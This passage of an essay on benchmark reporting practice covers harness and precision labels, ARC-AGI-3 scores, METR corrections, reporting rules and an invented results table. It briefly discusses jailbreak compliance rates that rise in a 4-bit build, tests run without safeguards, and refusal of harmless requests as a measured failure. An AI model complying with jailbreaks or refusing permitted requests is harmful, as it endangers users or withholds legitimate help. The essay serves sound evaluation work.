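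The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
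| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two columns used different harnesses but the same numerical precision, so the case is not evidence about quantization. However, a "4-bit" label can be lost in the same way.

People usually quote the best score from each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but those two runs used different effort levels as well as different harnesses. The gap between harnesses is 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 points at high effort.

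OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra in the same row as 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote states that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness but does not identify the harness used for the other scores.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without that caveat. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which makes Astra's score eight times Sol's instead of nearly thirteen times. The missing label therefore exaggerated Astra's lead but didn't change the ranking. The Next Web also notes that OpenAI hid nothing, since the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use.

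The other fair comparison would use Sol's score with the adapter's features. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. But those runs used the public games, while the 7.8% comes from a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. Putting 38.3% in OpenAI's table would therefore correct the mismatch in features but introduce a mismatch in games.

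Even the benchmark's own summary doesn't name the harness when it reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Only the body of the page explains that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness. Lack of space doesn't justify the omission, since Willison fitted both scores, their costs and the reason for the difference into two sentences. The headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) puts the Standard score first and labels the other.

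ARC Prize now promises in its testing policy to report the two conditions separately and label the harness for each result. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it will say so and explain why.

### Divisions, permanent records and open corrections

MLPerf Inference, the industry benchmark of computing speed, separates results according to what the submitter changed. Submitters to the closed division must use a model equivalent to the reference model. They may quantize it but not retrain it, and its accuracy must reach a fixed share of the reference score, commonly 99%, with a stricter 99.9% target for some tasks. The open division allows other models and retraining, so companies can publish nonstandard results without presenting them as standard.

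Suppose a 4-bit build of the 30-billion-weight model had to reach 99% of the headline score, which was 440 correct answers out of 500. It would need 436 correct answers (0.99 × 440 = 435.6), so the second evaluator's build, with 431, would miss the target. Her build could have missed by chance, because a fixed target doesn't allow for sampling error. Such a target works better as an entry requirement for a speed contest than as proof that two builds differ.

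Every Eval Ever, the shared database of evaluation results, preserves old scores by keeping every accepted record unchanged. Batzner and colleagues handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions, which leave the original in place. Each run also has a unique identifier, so a 4-bit rerun cannot overwrite a bf16 result even if both contributors typed the same model name. However, users have to work out for themselves which records are duplicates, and they can still copy the wrong one into a table.

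METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, had to correct numbers that many people had already quoted. Its 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model has a predicted success rate of 50%. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had penalized large values of β, which made the curves too shallow.

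A small error in β can noticeably change the horizon of a strong model. Suppose that a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. The formula then gives h = 2 × 4^(1/β):

- with β = 1, the horizon is 8 hours
- with β = 0.9, it is about 9.3 hours

METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The results page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, records the correction in a dated list of updates, but the one-line entry doesn't give the size of the change. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), published on 20 March, explains the error and charts the old and corrected values for every model, so a reader who had quoted an old number could find out why it had changed.

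The same post also reports supplementary results well. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon using only METR's private tasks, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR published these alternatives, explained what each changed, and kept its existing method for the main result.

### Six reporting rules

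Sources state some of the following rules for a narrower purpose, and the rest are inferences from the cases above.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fix the headline configuration before the run | CONSORT states it for trial outcomes, and Pape and colleagues for the choice of engine; inferred for precision and hardware |
| Put the configuration beside every number | ARC Prize states it for harnesses; inferred for precision, engine and host |
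| Never take the best score across configurations | Inferred |
| Mark substituted cells | Inferred, though OpenAI's footnotes partly do this |
| Version corrections and keep old values | Batzner and colleagues state it for database records; inferred for reports |
| Carry labels into summaries | Inferred |

An evaluator can follow the first rule by publishing a dated file that names the weights, engine, settings and hardware of the headline run. If something breaks, she can amend the file and explain why, as CONSORT allows. ARC Prize similarly had a standard condition in place to compare Astra's 99.9% with. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize's official leaderboard originally tested every model without a custom harness.

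The label beside every number should be in the cell or column heading, because an appendix is easily separated from the table. A short label such as "bf16, vLLM" is enough if it links to the full provenance record. The label should also mention missing questions, because a score on part of a test is not quite equivalent to a score on the full test. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems.

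Reporting the best score from several configurations inflates the result even if every configuration is equally good. Suppose each configuration's score varies around the same true value with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of six scores will exceed the true value by 1.3 points on average, and the highest of twelve by 1.6. A good 4-bit build typically loses about one point, so comparing a best-of-six bf16 score with a single 4-bit run could more than double the apparent loss.

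OpenAI discloses that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This is easier to defend than choosing among engines because users can often select the effort level themselves, but the highest score may still come from a lucky run. OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the Provider Adapter score at max effort. The published 99.9% matches the score at high effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the extra 1.3 points may be noise. ARC Prize's full table avoids this problem by showing the score at every effort level.

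When a score in a table comes partly or wholly from another system, the cell needs a visible mark and a note naming the source. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1's 30.4% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, comes from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. On a health test, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer the questions that Fable 5.1's provider refused. OpenAI discloses both substitutions in footnotes. Without them, readers would credit Fable with another system's answers. An empty cell is better than a substitute that the evaluator can't explain in a few words.

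Chen told Forlini that he would like companies to report what changed about an assessment whenever they revise a score. A useful correction gives the old score, the new score, the date and the reason. OpenAI's announcement does part of this for Sol's score on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities. The table shows 5.5%, with a note that a 300-turn limit held the score down and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Forlini had found that the page showed first one number and then the other.

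People who quote a score keep its label more often if the evaluator supplies a ready-to-quote sentence that includes it, such as "Example-30B scored 88.0% in bf16". The label makes the sentence only slightly longer. A sentence that compares two scores should label both, unless they share a configuration.

### The developer's reference or the users' build

These rules require a headline configuration but do not specify which one. One candidate is the developer's reference configuration, normally the released weights at their original precision, run in a well-tested inference engine. Other evaluators can reproduce it, and it gives different models a similar starting point. It also avoids blaming a developer for a third party's poor build.

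The argument for testing the build that users receive is that it is the only one they use. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, as Kaya notes, so a headline result measured in bf16 may describe a configuration that few people run.

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is similar. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, retain that reasoning, and OpenAI recommends evaluations that match its products. ARC Prize wants a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. Its case against custom software is strongest when that software encodes a strategy for the test. The Decoder describes one experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The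 objection applies much less to the two general-purpose settings that OpenAI changed.

Epoch AI considers a standard setup usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends using leading products to find out how capable the best systems are. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that operates the agent changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Adjusting that software separately for each model risks tuning it to the test.

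The precision used for the headline result should also depend on the report's subject. A report about a model should use the developer's reference configuration, while a report about a phone that ships with one particular 4-bit build should use that build. If the subject is unclear, the reference is the better default, because there is normally only one, whereas there may be dozens of user builds from which an evaluator could pick a flattering score. The reference result may not reflect ordinary use, so the report should include at least one supplementary run on a widely used build.

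Tests of dangerous capabilities are an exception, because the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do. OpenAI ran its main cybersecurity tests on Astra without production safeguards, a configuration most customers will never receive. A low score from a weakened build would be a poor headline result, since someone with the original weights could get better performance.

### When the supplementary run is less safe

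Suppose a model complies with 9.0% of jailbreak prompts in the headline run and 13.5% in a 4-bit build. The evaluator should report both figures separately. Their average, about 11.3%, describes neither build, and leaving out the worse score because it isn't the headline would deprive people who use the 4-bit build of the only direct evidence about it.

OpenAI's table shows how to report two safety results together, in separate, labelled rows. On an internal test of unsafe computer use, Sol failed in 22.0% of cases by itself and in 4.3% with an additional automatic reviewer. The second row alone would badly mislead someone deploying Sol without the reviewer.

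Publishing every bad result can make a model look dangerous just because it was tested thoroughly, since an evaluator who tests many harmless builds will probably get at least one false alarm. She should therefore report how many builds she tested and retest the build with the worst result on new prompts, while keeping the first result in the report. If a developer objects that someone else made the build, the report can name the build and its maker and still include the score.

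Publishing the result could also direct attackers to the weaker build. The evaluator can withhold the successful prompts and still publish the success rate. If she has to withhold the rate too, she should disclose the run and explain why its score is missing, as ARC Prize promises to do for omitted reasoning levels.

### A results table before and after correction

All scores and dates in this example are invented. The first evaluator ran three tests on the bf16 weights of the 30-billion-weight model, and the second evaluator ran four on her Q4_K_M build. A colleague combined their results in one column:

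| Test | Example-30B |
|---|---|
| General questions, correct | 88.0% |
| Science questions, correct | 50.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts complied with (lower is safer) | 9.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 6.0% |

In this scenario, each number came from a real run, but no single configuration produced all four. The colleague used the 4-bit build's science score because it was higher. He filled the last cell from the same build because nobody had run that test in bf16, and he left out that build's worse jailbreak result.

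The corrected table keeps the runs apart. Intervals are paired 90% intervals, in percentage points.

| Test | Headline: bf16, vLLM, four data-centre GPUs | Supplementary: Q4_K_M, llama.cpp, one RTX 4090 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, correct | 440 of 500 (88.0%) | 431 of 500 (86.2%) | −1.8 (−3.7 to +0.1) |
| Science questions, correct | 95 of 198 (48.0%) | 99 of 198 (50.0%) | +2.0 (−1.7 to +5.7) |
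| Jailbreak prompts complied with (lower is safer) | 36 of 400 (9.0%) | 54 of 400 (13.5%) | +4.5 (+2.1 to +6.9) |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | not run | 15 of 250 (6.0%) | – |

Two notes belong directly below it:

- Version 2, 12 October 2026. Version 1 gave 50.0% for science questions and 6.0% for harmless requests without saying that both came from the 4-bit build. It also omitted that build's jailbreak result. Version 1 remains available.
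- The engine and hardware changed along with the weights, so the shifts are not estimates of the effect of quantization.

A news story with room for one sentence could then say: "Example-30B complied with 9.0% of jailbreak prompts in its original bf16 format, and a 4-bit build run in different software complied with 13.5%."
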